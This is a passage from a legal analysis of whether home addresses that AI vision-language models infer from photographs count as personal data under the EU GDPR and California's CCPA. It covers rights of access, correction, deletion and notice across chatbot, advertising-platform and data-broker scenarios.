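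The photographer must also be identifiable to whoever holds the address, but a home address is often what makes an anonymous photographer identifiable.

A company could also cite *YS* to withhold the reasoning that a vision-language model may write out before it answers, such as a note that the tram is red and white and the window frames look Viennese. It could compare this reasoning to the case officer's analysis. The comparison has some basis, since remarks about trams are not about the woman being located, but the officer was applying law to facts that the applicant already knew, while the model's reasoning produces a new fact about her. If somebody ran the model to find her, the reasoning would probably also count as personal data under the purpose test in *Nowak*.

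A wrongly inferred address is still personal data, but it is less clear how the person can get it corrected. In *Nowak*, the CJEU held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which a controller collected the data. A candidate's wrong answers are accurate data because they are meant to show what the candidate didn't know, while an examiner's comment is inaccurate if it fails to record what the examiner really thought. A company could similarly argue that it holds an accurate record of the model's guess. That argument might work if the company stored the guess only to measure the model's performance, but it shouldn't work if the company treats the guess as the person's actual address when choosing advertising or selling data to a broker.

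The obvious way to correct a wrong address is to disclose the right one, so most people in her position would do better to ask for erasure.

The CJEU held in *Nowak* that one piece of information can relate to several people, as the examiner's comments related to both the candidate and the examiner. If a model places the woman in a flat where a stranger lives, the entry could also relate to that stranger through its effect, much as the bad IP data affected the family on the Kansas farm. No court has ruled on such a case, and the stranger would first have to find out that the entry existed.

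### Clinics and places of worship

Location is not itself a special category of data, but a place can reveal something that is. If the woman posts a picture of a corridor with a row of plastic chairs and a blue door, and a model identifies it as the waiting area of a cancer clinic, anyone who knows this can then guess about her health. Getting from the picture to the illness takes two deductions, but the rulings do not require the chain to be short. In *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, a note on the 2022 judgment, the law firm VBB expected the ruling to affect organisations that track location and companies that draw inferences with machine learning.

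It is less certain how likely the conclusion has to be. *Lindenapotheke* favours protection, because the court protected the customer's data while accepting that the customer might be buying for somebody else. By the same reasoning, the location of a person in a cancer clinic's waiting area would be protected, since that person is probably a patient or with one. *NADA Austria* points to the limit. A general hospital is full of staff, visitors and delivery drivers, so a single photo from its car park probably reveals no more about health than the name of a banned substance does, but twelve photos from the dialysis unit, all taken on Tuesdays, reveal much more. Similarly, being at a cathedral that draws thousands of tourists a day is weak evidence of a person's religion, while being at a small prayer hall at noon on a Friday is fairly strong evidence.

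If the place does reveal a special category of data, the site needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent, in addition to its legitimate interests.

The site might invoke the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", since she posted the picture herself. The CJEU reads this exception narrowly. In *Meta Platforms* it required that the person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative act, to make the data available to the general public. She posted a picture of a corridor, and it is hard to argue that she meant to reveal that she was at a cancer clinic. In C-446/21, decided in October 2024, noyb's founder Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, collected outside its platform, to personalise his advertising.

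These rulings create a practical problem that the court has not resolved. A company that works out where millions of photos were taken can't know in advance which ones come from clinics, and under *Meta Platforms* its lack of interest in anyone's health doesn't matter. Read literally, the rulings would make almost any large collection of such photos special category data. *NADA Austria* gives national courts some room to avoid that result by asking what a particular place reveals about a particular person.

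### Provided, observed and inferred data

European regulators sort personal data by how a controller came to hold them. *Provided* data are what a person knowingly hands over, such as a delivery address typed into a form. *Observed* data come from a person's use of a service or device, such as a phone's location or a fitness band's heart-rate readings. *Inferred* data are what the controller creates from the other two, such as a credit score. The Article 29 Working Party used this division in its guidelines on profiling, as did its successor, the European Data Protection Board, in its guidelines on targeted advertising on social media.

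Recorded location is therefore usually observed data. An address that a site deduces from a photo is inferred data, although the photo is provided. For estimated location, the IP address is observed, but the town that a database assigns to it is closer to an inference.

All three are personal data. The division matters most for data portability, the right under Article 20 of the GDPR to receive one's data in a machine-readable format and take them to another company. The right covers only data that the person "has provided" to the controller, and only if the controller processes them by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. In guidelines revised in April 2017, the Working Party interpreted "provided" broadly to include observed data, such as location data. It excluded inferred data because the controller, not the person, creates them.

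The loss is small for a single address, because the woman knows where she lives. It would matter more to a man whose photo app has reconstructed twenty years of travel from pictures that never had coordinates. If he moves to a competitor, he can demand his pictures, and any positions his phone recorded for the app, in a form the competitor can import. The controller does not have to make the reconstructed travel history portable, though he can still see it, because the right of access covers inferred data, as the credit agency case confirms.

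When a company must tell people how it uses their data also depends on where the data came from. Article 13 covers data collected from the person and requires notice at the time of collection. In December 2025, the CJEU held that this includes footage of passengers from body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, even though the passengers hand nothing over (C-422/24). Article 14 covers data the company did not get from the person. It allows up to a month in most cases and has more exceptions, including one for when giving notice would take disproportionate effort.

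The CJEU's *Másdi* (2024), case C-169/23, largely settled whether the GDPR's notice rules cover data that a controller generates itself. A Hungarian complained that the authority that issued his COVID-19 certificate had not given him a proper privacy notice. The authority relied on an exception in Article 14 for cases where a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects the person's interests. It had received some of the certificate's data from other bodies and generated the rest. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the court held that the exception covers all data not collected directly from the person, including data the controller generated in performing its tasks.

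The complainant's side lost that argument, but the reasoning helps people in the woman's position. An exception to Article 14 can cover generated data only if Article 14 applies to such data. A site that deduces her address from a photo would then have to notify her that it had done so, unless an exception applied. However, *Másdi* concerned a public authority carrying out a legal duty, and the CJEU has not considered a private company that generates data from material people gave it themselves.

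Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that such gaps make inferences "economy class" personal data. They were partly criticizing *YS*, and later rulings on access and special category data have weakened their argument, though it still holds for portability and, to a lesser extent, for notice.

### Whether a ruling on sexual orientation decides a case about place

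A sceptic can accept all of these rulings and still deny that C-184/20 has any bearing on addresses. The CJEU's reasoning in that case was about a list of protected information that includes sexual orientation. The list has its own stricter rules, which would lose their effect if companies could get round them by deduction. Location isn't on the list, so the GDPR has no stricter rules on location that could cover an inferred address, and the argument from effectiveness doesn't apply. At most, the ruling establishes that a protected fact may be deduced from a place, as it may be from a shopping receipt.

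C-184/20 concerned sensitive data, but an inferred address is personal data even without that ruling, because Article 4(1) of the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. *Nowak* and the credit agency case interpreted the same words, and neither involved sensitive data. The exam mark and the credit score in those cases were both conclusions that somebody else drew about a person. It would be strange to treat a company's estimate of where a woman lives differently from its estimate of whether she pays her bills.

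An address deduced from a skyline would fall under "any information" in the GDPR's definition of personal data, even if it isn't "location data", a term the definition also uses.

The CJEU has also treated conclusions about place as a privacy matter in their own right. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. According to the court's fact sheet *Protection of personal data* (2024), these records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where. The judges called the interference particularly serious partly because such records, taken together, allow precise conclusions about people's private lives, including where they live and how they move around. But the records already included location, and the companies were storing them for the police, so the case supports the woman's position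 only by analogy.

The objection still holds wherever a rule depends on how a location was obtained. Even a generous reading of the GDPR cannot extend the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule to a photograph, and the GDPR's portability right covers only data the person "provided". If the EU attached special duties to location data as such, as California has done with precise geolocation, the CJEU would have to decide whether a deduced address qualified. C-184/20 would then be much more useful to the woman than it is now, because companies could try to avoid the stricter rules by deducing locations.

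## California's rules on inferences

The CCPA explicitly includes inferences in its list of personal information, as entry K. According to Blanke (2022), it was the first US statute to do so. The EU court, by contrast, had to interpret "any information" as including conclusions about a person.

Entry K left open whether consumers could ask to see conclusions that a company had reached by itself. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, asked the Attorney General whether they could. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded that consumers can see such inferences unless the business shows that an exception applies. The opinion, dated 10 March 2022, does not bind the courts, although they usually give the Attorney General's opinions some weight. It interprets the original act, but Bonta and Lee added that the 2020 amendments did not change their conclusions.

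### The two conditions

Bonta and Lee describe an inference as a characteristic that a business deduces about a consumer, such as "married", "homeowner" or "likely voter". In their reading, an inference is itself personal information if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is that the inference comes from a type of information on the act's list. The list includes visual information, online activity and other inferences, so a photo of a skyline and a year of posts both qualify. It doesn't matter whether the business drew the inference or bought it from a broker.

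The second condition is that the business uses the inference to create a profile about a consumer or, in Bonta and Lee's paraphrase, to predict "a salient consumer characteristic". The condition excludes inferences that a business uses for reasons other than predicting, targeting or affecting what consumers do.

Entry K doesn't list location among the things a profile reflects, so an address has to count as a characteristic or be used to infer one. Bonta and Lee's "homeowner" example suggests that facts about someone's home can count as characteristics, and advertisers usually want an address to infer income or shopping habits.

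### Why creating an inference counts as collecting it

The right to know covers the specific pieces of personal information that a business "has collected about" a consumer. Kiley's letter raised the argument that a business generates its inferences and doesn't collect them from anyone. Bonta and Lee rejected it because the act refers to information collected *about* the consumer, not only information collected *from* the consumer. They reasoned that once a business has created an inference, it becomes part of the information the business has collected about that person.

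The word "about" shows that the information can come from somebody other than the consumer, but not that creating information counts as collecting it. The act defines collecting as "buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving, or accessing" personal information by any means. None of these six words obviously covers inferring information, though "obtaining" could, and Bonta and Lee didn't discuss the definition.

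Bonta and Lee had a better argument from the act's purpose. The Legislature passed the CCPA after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm took data on about 87 million Facebook users and inferred their party and voting behaviour. Much of the value of personal data to businesses comes from inferences, which consumers can rarely see. A right to know that covered only the raw data would not have covered the practice that prompted the law. Their conclusion is probably right for that reason, but a court that closely followed the definition of collecting could disagree.

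### Trade secrets

Companies had also warned that disclosing inferences would expose their trade secrets. Bonta and Lee agreed that the CCPA doesn't require a business to disclose trade secrets. But they distinguished the algorithm, which may be secret, from its conclusion about a consumer, which is all that the consumer receives.

The California Attorney General's opinion left open whether an inference could itself be a trade secret, and noted that nobody had given the office a concrete example of one. Under California law, a business that makes this claim has to prove that the information has economic value because others don't know it, and that the business made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A business that refuses a request also has to explain what it is withholding and why, so replying "proprietary information" isn't enough.

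This defence looks weak for an inferred address. If a photo site has worked out where the woman with the balcony lives, it can tell her the address without revealing which model or prompt it used. The defence might be stronger for a score that combines her address with hundreds of other facts, if a competitor could work out the formula from enough of these scores.

### An address given once and an address kept

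Bonta and Lee's example of an inference that falls outside entry K involves location. A business combines a customer's details with online postal information to get the nine-digit zip code it needs for a delivery. If the business then deletes the code and doesn't use it to identify the customer or predict anything about them, Bonta and Lee see no inference that it would have to disclose. The result depends on what the business did with the code, not on the code being imprecise, since a nine-digit zip code often narrows an address to one side of a block or a single large building.

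Suppose a stranger gives the balcony photo to a chatbot, which names the building, and the chatbot's company then deletes the conversation. The company has built no profile of the woman and would have nothing to show her if she asked, so her address is in much the same position as the zip code. If the company saves the conversation, her address stays in the stranger's chat history, but the company still isn't using it to predict anything about her. It probably couldn't connect the record to her either, unless she could identify the conversation.

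Entry K protects the woman least when the inference is most dangerous to her. Its second condition depends on what a business does with an inference, and the stranger isn't a business. The stranger may use her address to turn up at her door, whereas the shop used the zip code to deliver something its customer had ordered.

An address in an advertising profile clearly meets both conditions. If the photo site runs the model on its users' pictures, stores the woman's address in her account and uses it to choose her ads, it has inferred the address from visual information and is using it to target her, so she can ask to see it. Using the address for a single ad and then deleting it would still be targeting, but the site would have no address to show her if she asked later.

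An address that fails the second condition may still be personal information. Postal addresses have their own entry in the act's list, which is not exhaustive, and the general definition covers anything that could reasonably be linked with a particular consumer. Bonta and Lee said only that the zip code was not a disclosable *inference*. The definitions in the California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) also suggest that information can be personal even if a business holds it only briefly. They allow a business to use personal information for "short-term, transient use", provided that it doesn't disclose the information to another third party or build a profile from it. A chatbot that tells a stranger where the woman lives seems to break the condition on disclosure.

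The objection to this route is that it would make the profile condition nearly redundant, since almost any inference about a person "relates to" that person. The reply is that an address, unlike "likely voter", is on the list by name, however the business obtained it. Nobody has settled the point. CalPrivacy listed geolocation data and inferences separately when it described what the data broker Cybba sold, but it did not indicate where an inferred location would belong.

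### Inferences from public posts

Bonta and Lee also considered inferences from public sources. A business doesn't have to disclose birth records or tax rolls, because the act excludes publicly available information. They concluded that it must still disclose what it infers from them. The entries on the list describe kinds of information, such as property records, without distinguishing public sources from private ones.

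At the time, the exclusion covered little more than government records. The version that took effect in 2023 also excludes information that consumers or the media have made public. It also excludes information passed on by someone the consumer told, unless the consumer had restricted it to a specific audience. A separate exclusion covers lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern. The act therefore probably covers the woman's photo only if she limited who could see it, for instance by sharing it only with friends.

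A company could now argue that a public photo isn't personal information, so an inference from it doesn't meet entry K's requirement of being drawn from "information identified in this subdivision". But Bonta and Lee rejected the same argument for tax rolls in 2022, and the amendment widened the exclusion without changing how it relates to entry K. Bonta and Lee knew about the amendment when they wrote that it wouldn't change their conclusions, though they didn't discuss this part of it.

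The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) has since taken the same position under the wider exclusion. *In the Matter of Background Alert, Inc* (2025) concerned a people-search website where customers entered a name and a state and paid for a report compiled from records of births, arrests, marriages and professional licences. Background Alert also looked for patterns in these records to identify people who "may somehow be associated with" the person, such as relatives, roommates and partners. The agency found that these associations were inferences, and therefore personal information, even though the company had drawn them from public records. Background Alert agreed to stop operating as a data broker for three years or pay $50,000.

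*More Scrutiny of California Data Brokers*, a note by the law firm BakerHostetler, describes this as the agency's first settlement to deal with inferences and as consistent with the Attorney General's opinion. It is a limited precedent because the violation was a failure to register as a data broker, the company admitted the facts, and nobody argued the other side. The sources were also government records, which the exclusion had always covered, rather than posts that consumers had published themselves.

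CalPrivacy's *Order of Decision and Stipulated Order LocateSmarter LLC* (2026) mentions another inference that probably came from public records. LocateSmarter told clients whether consumers were "litigious", meaning they had filed lawsuits before. The company also gave clients access to Social Security numbers, so the case didn't depend on the inference.

A better argument for a company that has inferred an address from a public photo is that the address itself is public. If the woman's caption names her building, or the name is legible over the door, she has arguably made the address available to everyone. If she owns the flat, the county's property records may connect her name to it. The argument is much weaker if the photo shows only a skyline and a railing, because a model or a skilled person had to work out the address. If everything deducible from a public post counted as public, entry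 K would hardly apply to social media, which supplied the data in the scandal that led to the act.

If Bonta and Lee's approach holds, a company that copied the woman's public photo could refuse to give her the photo but would have to give her the address it had worked out, which is a little odd. Under the GDPR, she might be entitled to both.

### Personal information inside AI systems

The Legislature has since amended the CCPA to list the formats in which personal information can exist, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The amendment, AB 1008 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on 28 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1008* (2024), and took effect on 1 January 2025.

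A clause in an earlier version of AB 1008 would have stopped information from counting as publicly available if a business had scraped it from websites in bulk, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). That would have brought millions of public photos under the act. Industry groups objected that public information doesn't become private because of how somebody collects it, and that the clause would violate the First Amendment. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop it, so the exclusion for public posts doesn't depend on whether a person or a scraper collected them.

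The same version named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", the numbers adjusted during training, as a possible format. Opponents said that weights contain no personal data and that a company couldn't search them to answer a deletion request. Bauer-Kahan replied that a language model is in effect a compressed copy of its training data, so a business could use one to pass customers' details to a buyer. The final wording, "artificial intelligence systems", was meant to be clearer. But Hintze Law's *California Enacts "genAI" Laws That Introduce New Privacy and Transparency Requirements* (2024) points out that the act doesn't define the term, so it isn't clear whether the act covers the model itself or only its training data and answers.

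CalPrivacy's staff thought the bill restated existing law. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, wrote that information in an AI system remains subject to access, deletion and correction requests. As an example of memorisation, she described researchers at Indiana University giving ChatGPT's programming interface the names and email addresses of New York Times reporters, which later queries could make it output.

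AB 1008 fits well if a model saw the woman's name and address together in training and can repeat them. It fits inferred location less well, because a model that recognises Vienna's rooftops need not have learned anything about her. Jiang and colleagues found that current models work out most photo locations instead of recalling them, and an address worked out this way isn't in the model before somebody supplies the photo. The model is still "capable of outputting" her address, but read very literally, that phrase would cover nearly everyone's address. The more sensible reading is that AB 1008 describes where personal information can be, and that there must first be some information about a particular person. The law would then cover an assistant's memory of a user's inferred home town between conversations, but not a model's general knowledge of places.

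### Profiling and risk assessments

The act defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, including by predicting their "location, or movements". CalPrivacy's current regulations repeat this definition with some additions. Running a model on the woman's photo to find out where she lives fits the definition if the photo or her account details are personal information.

The definition imposes no duty by itself, but it is used in CalPrivacy's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. Those rules apply only if a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in a significant decision, such as one about a loan, housing, a job, education or healthcare. A lender whose software rejected applicants because of a neighbourhood inferred from their photos would have to notify them beforehand and, with some exceptions,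 let them opt out. The rules expressly exclude advertising.

The duty to assess risks is broader and covers location in two ways, the first being when a business tries to infer it. The California Privacy Protection Agency requires an assessment before a business uses automated processing to infer, among other things, the location or movements of its job applicants, students, employees or contractors from "systematic observation" of them. This observation must be methodical and regular, or continuous, and can include video recording and licence plate recognition. An employer would need an assessment if it ran a model every week on the backgrounds of its staff's recorded video calls to check who was working from home. It probably would not need one to run the model on a single holiday photo, and a photo site that ran the model on its ordinary users' photos would not be covered by this requirement.

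A business can also draw inferences from location, as in the rule on sensitive locations described in the section on precise geolocation. That rule applies only if the business uses somebody's presence at a place such as a clinic to infer something else about them, such as their health. Working out that the person was there isn't enough, and neither is delivering goods to the clinic or driving somebody there.

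If the photo site sells the woman's inferred address, or shares it for advertising across other companies' sites, it needs a risk assessment, because selling or sharing any personal information requires one. If the site keeps the address and uses it only for ads on its own pages, whether it needs an assessment depends on whether the address is sensitive, and so on whether it was "derived from a device". Training a model to recognise faces also requires an assessment, but training one to recognise places doesn't.

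A business that needs an assessment must identify in writing a specific purpose for the processing ("to improve our services" is too vague), the least information that would serve that purpose, how long it will keep the information, and what harm could follow. CalPrivacy's examples of harm include processing that creates an opportunity for physical or sexual violence, which is an obvious danger of revealing where somebody lives. The stated goal of the assessments is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. By 1 April 2028, businesses must send the agency a summary of their 2026 and 2027 assessments, and either the agency or the Attorney General can require businesses to submit the full reports within 30 days.

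The general limit on unexpected uses may protect the woman more than any of this, as long as her photo isn't public. CalPrivacy gives the example of a cloud storage service that wants to use its customers' information to develop unrelated facial recognition software, and says this use is only weakly linked to what customers expect. Working out where customers live from their stored photos looks similar, so the service would probably need their consent.

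### The right to delete from 2027

Bonta and Lee's distinction between "from" and "about" also had a drawback for consumers. The right to know covers information collected about a consumer, but the right to delete has covered only information collected *from* the consumer. If an inference counts as information about the consumer because it didn't come from her, it is hard to also count it as information collected from her. The woman could therefore learn that a company had inferred her address and might still be unable to have it deleted.

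SB 923 lets consumers ask a business to delete personal information it has collected "from or about" them, according to the bill text published by CalMatters (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law on 27 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB923* (2026). The Senate had passed the final version with no votes against, and the Assembly had passed it 49 to 14. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's default rule, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained* (2026).

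The case for including inferences in the right to delete is that this right now also uses the word "about", which the Attorney General had already interpreted. If an inference that a business creates is information "collected about" a consumer under one right, it would be strange for the same words to mean something narrower under another right in the same act. California courts often assume that legislators know how the Attorney General has read a statute. The Legislature also declared that the right to delete should apply to all personal information about the consumer, "regardless of source".

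No court or regulator is known to have adopted this reading of the new wording. The evidence against it is that the Legislature, the bill's author and its sponsor all seem to have been thinking about purchased data. The Legislature's findings describe information that businesses collect from third parties. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Consumer privacy requests* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, whose example is a shop that buys demographic data and purchase histories from brokers. CalPrivacy, which sponsored the bill, described the problem the same way in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). None of them mentions conclusions that a company draws for itself.

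The *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, a set of rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) in force since January 2026, explicitly includes "inferences made from the personal information" in what a data broker must delete. A company could argue that the Legislature would have used similar words in SB 923 if it had wanted the same result. The counterargument is that it didn't need to, since entry K already makes inferences personal information. On balance, the reading that includes inferences seems better, because the broad wording was deliberate even if the examples were narrow. CalPrivacy could make this much clearer when it updates its general regulations, which still define a deletion request by what a business collected "from the consumer".

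Even on that reading, a company could keep an inferred address if it reasonably needed it for certain purposes, such as security, completing a transaction, meeting a legal obligation, or internal uses that fit the consumer's expectations. Industry groups also wanted companies to be able to comply by keeping the data but no longer using it for non-exempt purposes. They said Virginia's law allowed this, but the bill doesn't include that option.

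Deleting an inference also doesn't stop a company from drawing it again. If the woman gave the photo privately to the site, she can have it deleted along with the address. If a company copied the photo from her public page, the photo is probably outside the act, so the company could delete her address, keep the photo and run the model on it again. SB 923 lets a business that got information from a source other than the consumer keep a minimal record to ensure the information stays deleted. For an inferred address, that record would have to include an instruction not to infer it again.

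## One photograph under both laws

In a scenario from *Nowhere to Hide?*, Privacy International's February 2026 report on AI geolocation, a blogger posts a photo of the sunset from her balcony, without coordinates, and a vision-language model works out where she lives. The report came out of a project with three universities, funded by the UK AI Security Institute. Its legal position is that an inferred location is personal data once it is linked to a person.

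That is a sound reading of the GDPR, and the EU court's rulings on deduced facts support it. But it leaves open who, if anyone, has legal obligations to the woman, and what she can do if nobody stored the address. Privacy International also warns that these models can turn an ordinary photo into "sensitive personal information". An inferred address is sensitive in the everyday sense, but neither law clearly classifies it that way.

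The answers depend on who ran the model and why. Suppose the woman's blog is public, and she lives in Vienna for the GDPR analysis and in Long Beach for the CCPA analysis.

### What regulators have issued

As of early December 2026, no data protection authority in Europe, including the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is known to have issued a decision or guidance on AI models that infer where a photo was taken, or to have received a complaint about such models.

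The nearest guidance comes from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD. *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) covers people who upload pictures of others to AI systems. It advises that such an upload is processing of personal data, however trivial the purpose, and that a person can be identifiable from their surroundings as well as from their face. It doesn't mention inferring locations, and it is about pictures *of* people, so applying it to a photograph of a sunset means accepting that the surroundings can identify the photographer. That seems a small step when they reveal her home.

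Other recent statements are less relevant. The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), on the site of the EDPS, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, concerns fake images of real people. The ICO's *One click too many* (2026), part of a campaign on children's privacy, includes a call for families to talk about location sharing.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the practice is rare or harmless. People can complain only if they know what happened, and the AEPD points out that they usually don't know which AI system someone used on their picture, how long the provider kept it, or whom to ask to erase it.

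### A stranger asks a chatbot

A man who reads the blog copies the sunset photo, gives it to a chatbot and asks where it was taken. The chatbot names her building.

The man decides why the model examines the photo, which would normally make him a controller. But the GDPR exempts individuals acting in a "purely personal or household activity". According to gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, such activity can include keeping addresses, social networking and online activity. The Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* adds that people lose the exemption if they use the data in connection with professional or commercial activity or make it public. So neither a private investigator nor a man who posts her address on a forum can rely on it.

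The CJEU reads the household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), the Court refused it to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page. In *Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014), the Court refused it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street, because the camera pointed outwards from his private setting. In 2018, the Court refused it to Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited (C-25/17).

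If the man is only curious, the exemption probably covers him. If he uses the address to wait outside her building, one could argue from *Ryneš* and the Jehovah's Witnesses case that he has left his private sphere. She would do better to go to the police. The AEPD notes that where there are clear signs of a crime, the case belongs to police, prosecutors and courts. It adds that the rights to honour, privacy and one's own image can apply even when data protection law doesn't.

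The exemption doesn't cover the chatbot company, because under recital 18 the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for private processing. The company makes a controller's decisions when it chooses the model, the retention period and the questions the model may answer. It may also use uploaded images for its own purposes, such as detecting misuse or improving the service. The company could argue that it only follows the man's instructions and is his processor. That argument fits a business customer with a contract better than a member of the public who has clicked to accept the company's standard terms.

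A better defence is that the company doesn't know whose balcony it is. If the man uploads the photo without a name, the company can link it to a building but not to a person. The CJEU's ruling in *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (C-319/22, 2023) weakens this defence. It held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to an owner and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it to them. By the same reasoning, if the company gives an address to a man who knows whose blog the photo came from, that address would be personal data for the company too. The comparison is imperfect because a carmaker knows who receives its data, while a chatbot company may not know what its user knows.

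Her claim could also fail on geographic grounds. If a man in Texas uses a chatbot from a small American company with no office in the EU, the company isn't offering the woman in Vienna any service, and answering one question about her is hardly "monitoring" her behaviour.

If the GDPR does apply, the company needs a lawful basis. Its contract with the man does not provide one, because the contract basis in Article 6 applies only if the woman herself is a party. She hasn't consented either. In the AEPD's view, having once been on a social network does not make a picture generally available for loading into AI tools, and the further the use is from the original context, the stronger the justification has to be.

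That leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis. Under the test restated in the European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024), the company must identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's rights don't outweigh it. The first two steps are easy for a service that helps people label old holiday photos or lets journalists check where a picture was taken. The third depends on what the user asks. A request to find out where a particular woman lives should fail, but if the user uploads the same photo and asks only "where is this?", the company can't tell why they want to know. The company can't weigh each request by hand, so it has to build the balancing into the product, for instance by having the model name only the city when a photo seems to show the view from someone's home.

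The company got the photo from the man, so Article 14 of the GDPR governs what it must tell the woman. It usually has up to a month to notify her, but if it intends to disclose the data to someone else, it must notify her by the time of the first disclosure. A chatbot discloses her address seconds after producing it, so on a literal reading the company would have to notify her before answering.

The controller can't inform the woman in the photograph directly because it doesn't know how to reach her. It would have to rely on the exception for disproportionate effort. Under the UK's version of the article, in *Rights of the data subject*, whether the exception applies depends on the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place, among other things. A controller that uses the exception must still protect people's interests, including by publishing the information. In practice,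 it would add a paragraph to an online privacy policy, which the woman has no reason to read.

California's law gives her less protection. The man isn't a business, so the CCPA doesn't apply to him even if he publishes the address. The chatbot company may be covered, but it doesn't use the answer to build a profile, so the answer isn't an inference under entry K. If the company could reasonably link the answer to her, it might count as a postal address or geolocation data, but it might count as precise geolocation only on the broad reading of "derived from a device". Even if she won on all these points, she would be asking for an address in somebody else's chat history, and the act doesn't require a business to link information to a consumer if it doesn't ordinarily hold the information that way.

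### Access, correction and erasure without a record

Suppose the woman suspects what happened and writes to the chatbot company under the GDPR. If the company has deleted the conversation, it can truthfully answer that it holds nothing about her. She would also have to write to every other chatbot company, since she doesn't know which one the man used.

If the company still has the conversation, it is stored under the man's account and doesn't mention her name. Under Article 11, a controller that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to meet most individual requests, unless the person supplies information that lets it identify them. She could send the sunset photo for the company to match against its stored conversations, but that would mean scanning other users' chats to answer one request, and Article 11 doesn't oblige a controller to collect extra information solely to answer such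 a request. If the company found the match, she could in principle ask who had received her address. The man's privacy rights would weigh against naming him, though a court might well find his interest weaker than hers.

If the chatbot names a block two streets from the right one, the GDPR's duty of accuracy becomes an issue. The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT held in May 2024 that warnings about unreliable answers help users avoid misreading them but don't satisfy this duty. Training slides by Digitalakademie@bw (2024), a digital academy in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, quote the taskforce's passage on accuracy.

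But a company can only correct data if there is something to correct. In a 2024 complaint about ChatGPT, noyb objected that the chatbot kept stating the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block answers about him. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* says more generally that AI companies struggle to meet people's rights because of how the models work.

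A wrong location inferred from a photo is harder to correct than a wrong birthday. A model can learn a birthday, but it stores no location for this balcony that anyone could change. It infers the location from rooftops and light each time someone uploads the photo, and it may give a different wrong building next time. Retraining it on the correct address would reveal the address to everyone who asked.

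Erasure has the same weakness. If the company keeps no record, it has nothing to erase, and it can still locate the photo for the next person who uploads it. The right to object under Article 21 would be more useful, because it applies to processing based on legitimate interests and doesn't require the company to hold a file on the woman. To honour her objection, a company could store a digital fingerprint of the sunset photo and refuse to locate any upload that matched it. She may reasonably prefer this, even though the company would have to keep a permanent record of her.

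### The platform works out her address for advertising

Now suppose the company that hosts the blog runs a model over its users' pictures and stores the woman's probable address in her account to choose advertisements. One of Privacy International's concerns is that platforms might make money from inferred locations.

This case is simpler under the GDPR. The platform is the controller because it decides the purpose and the method. The household exemption does not apply to it, and it knows whose photo it is. The platform is also profiling, which both the GDPR and the CCPA define to include predicting a person's location or movements.

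The platform almost certainly needs consent. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU accepted the contract basis only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to personalise advertising from their data without asking. Both points apply more strongly here. The platform can display a blogger's sunset photograph without knowing where she lives. Even with her consent, it may hold only the data it needs, and to advertise a bakery it needs to know her district, not her building.

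If the platform already plans to do this when she uploads the photo, it must tell her then, because she is providing the photo herself. If it decides to do so later, it must tell her before the new use begins. The address it generates arguably falls under Article 14's separate one-month rule, but a proper request for consent would have to explain the plan beforehand anyway.

She can exercise all her rights because the platform has an entry in her account. She can see the address, have a wrong one corrected or removed, and withdraw her consent. If the platform relied on a legal basis other than consent, she could still object to direct marketing, and the GDPR gives the platform no grounds to refuse. If the platform ran the model again for each advertisement and stored nothing, it would have less to show her, but it would still have to honor her withdrawal.

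In California the platform is a covered business if it meets one of the thresholds. The address is an inference under entry K, and it also seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "geolocation data". The platform can start once it has given notice, so the woman's best argument is the limit on unexpected uses. Hardly anyone expects a blog host to work out their home address from a sunset photo.

She can ask to see the address and correct it, and from January 2027 she can probably have it deleted under SB 923. If the platform only uses the address for advertisements on its own pages, there is no sale or sharing for her to opt out of. The right to limit would let her restrict that use, but whether it applies depends on the unsettled meaning of "derived from a device".

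### A data broker does it in bulk

A broker copies millions of public photos, runs a model on each, and sells lists that match account names to probable home addresses.

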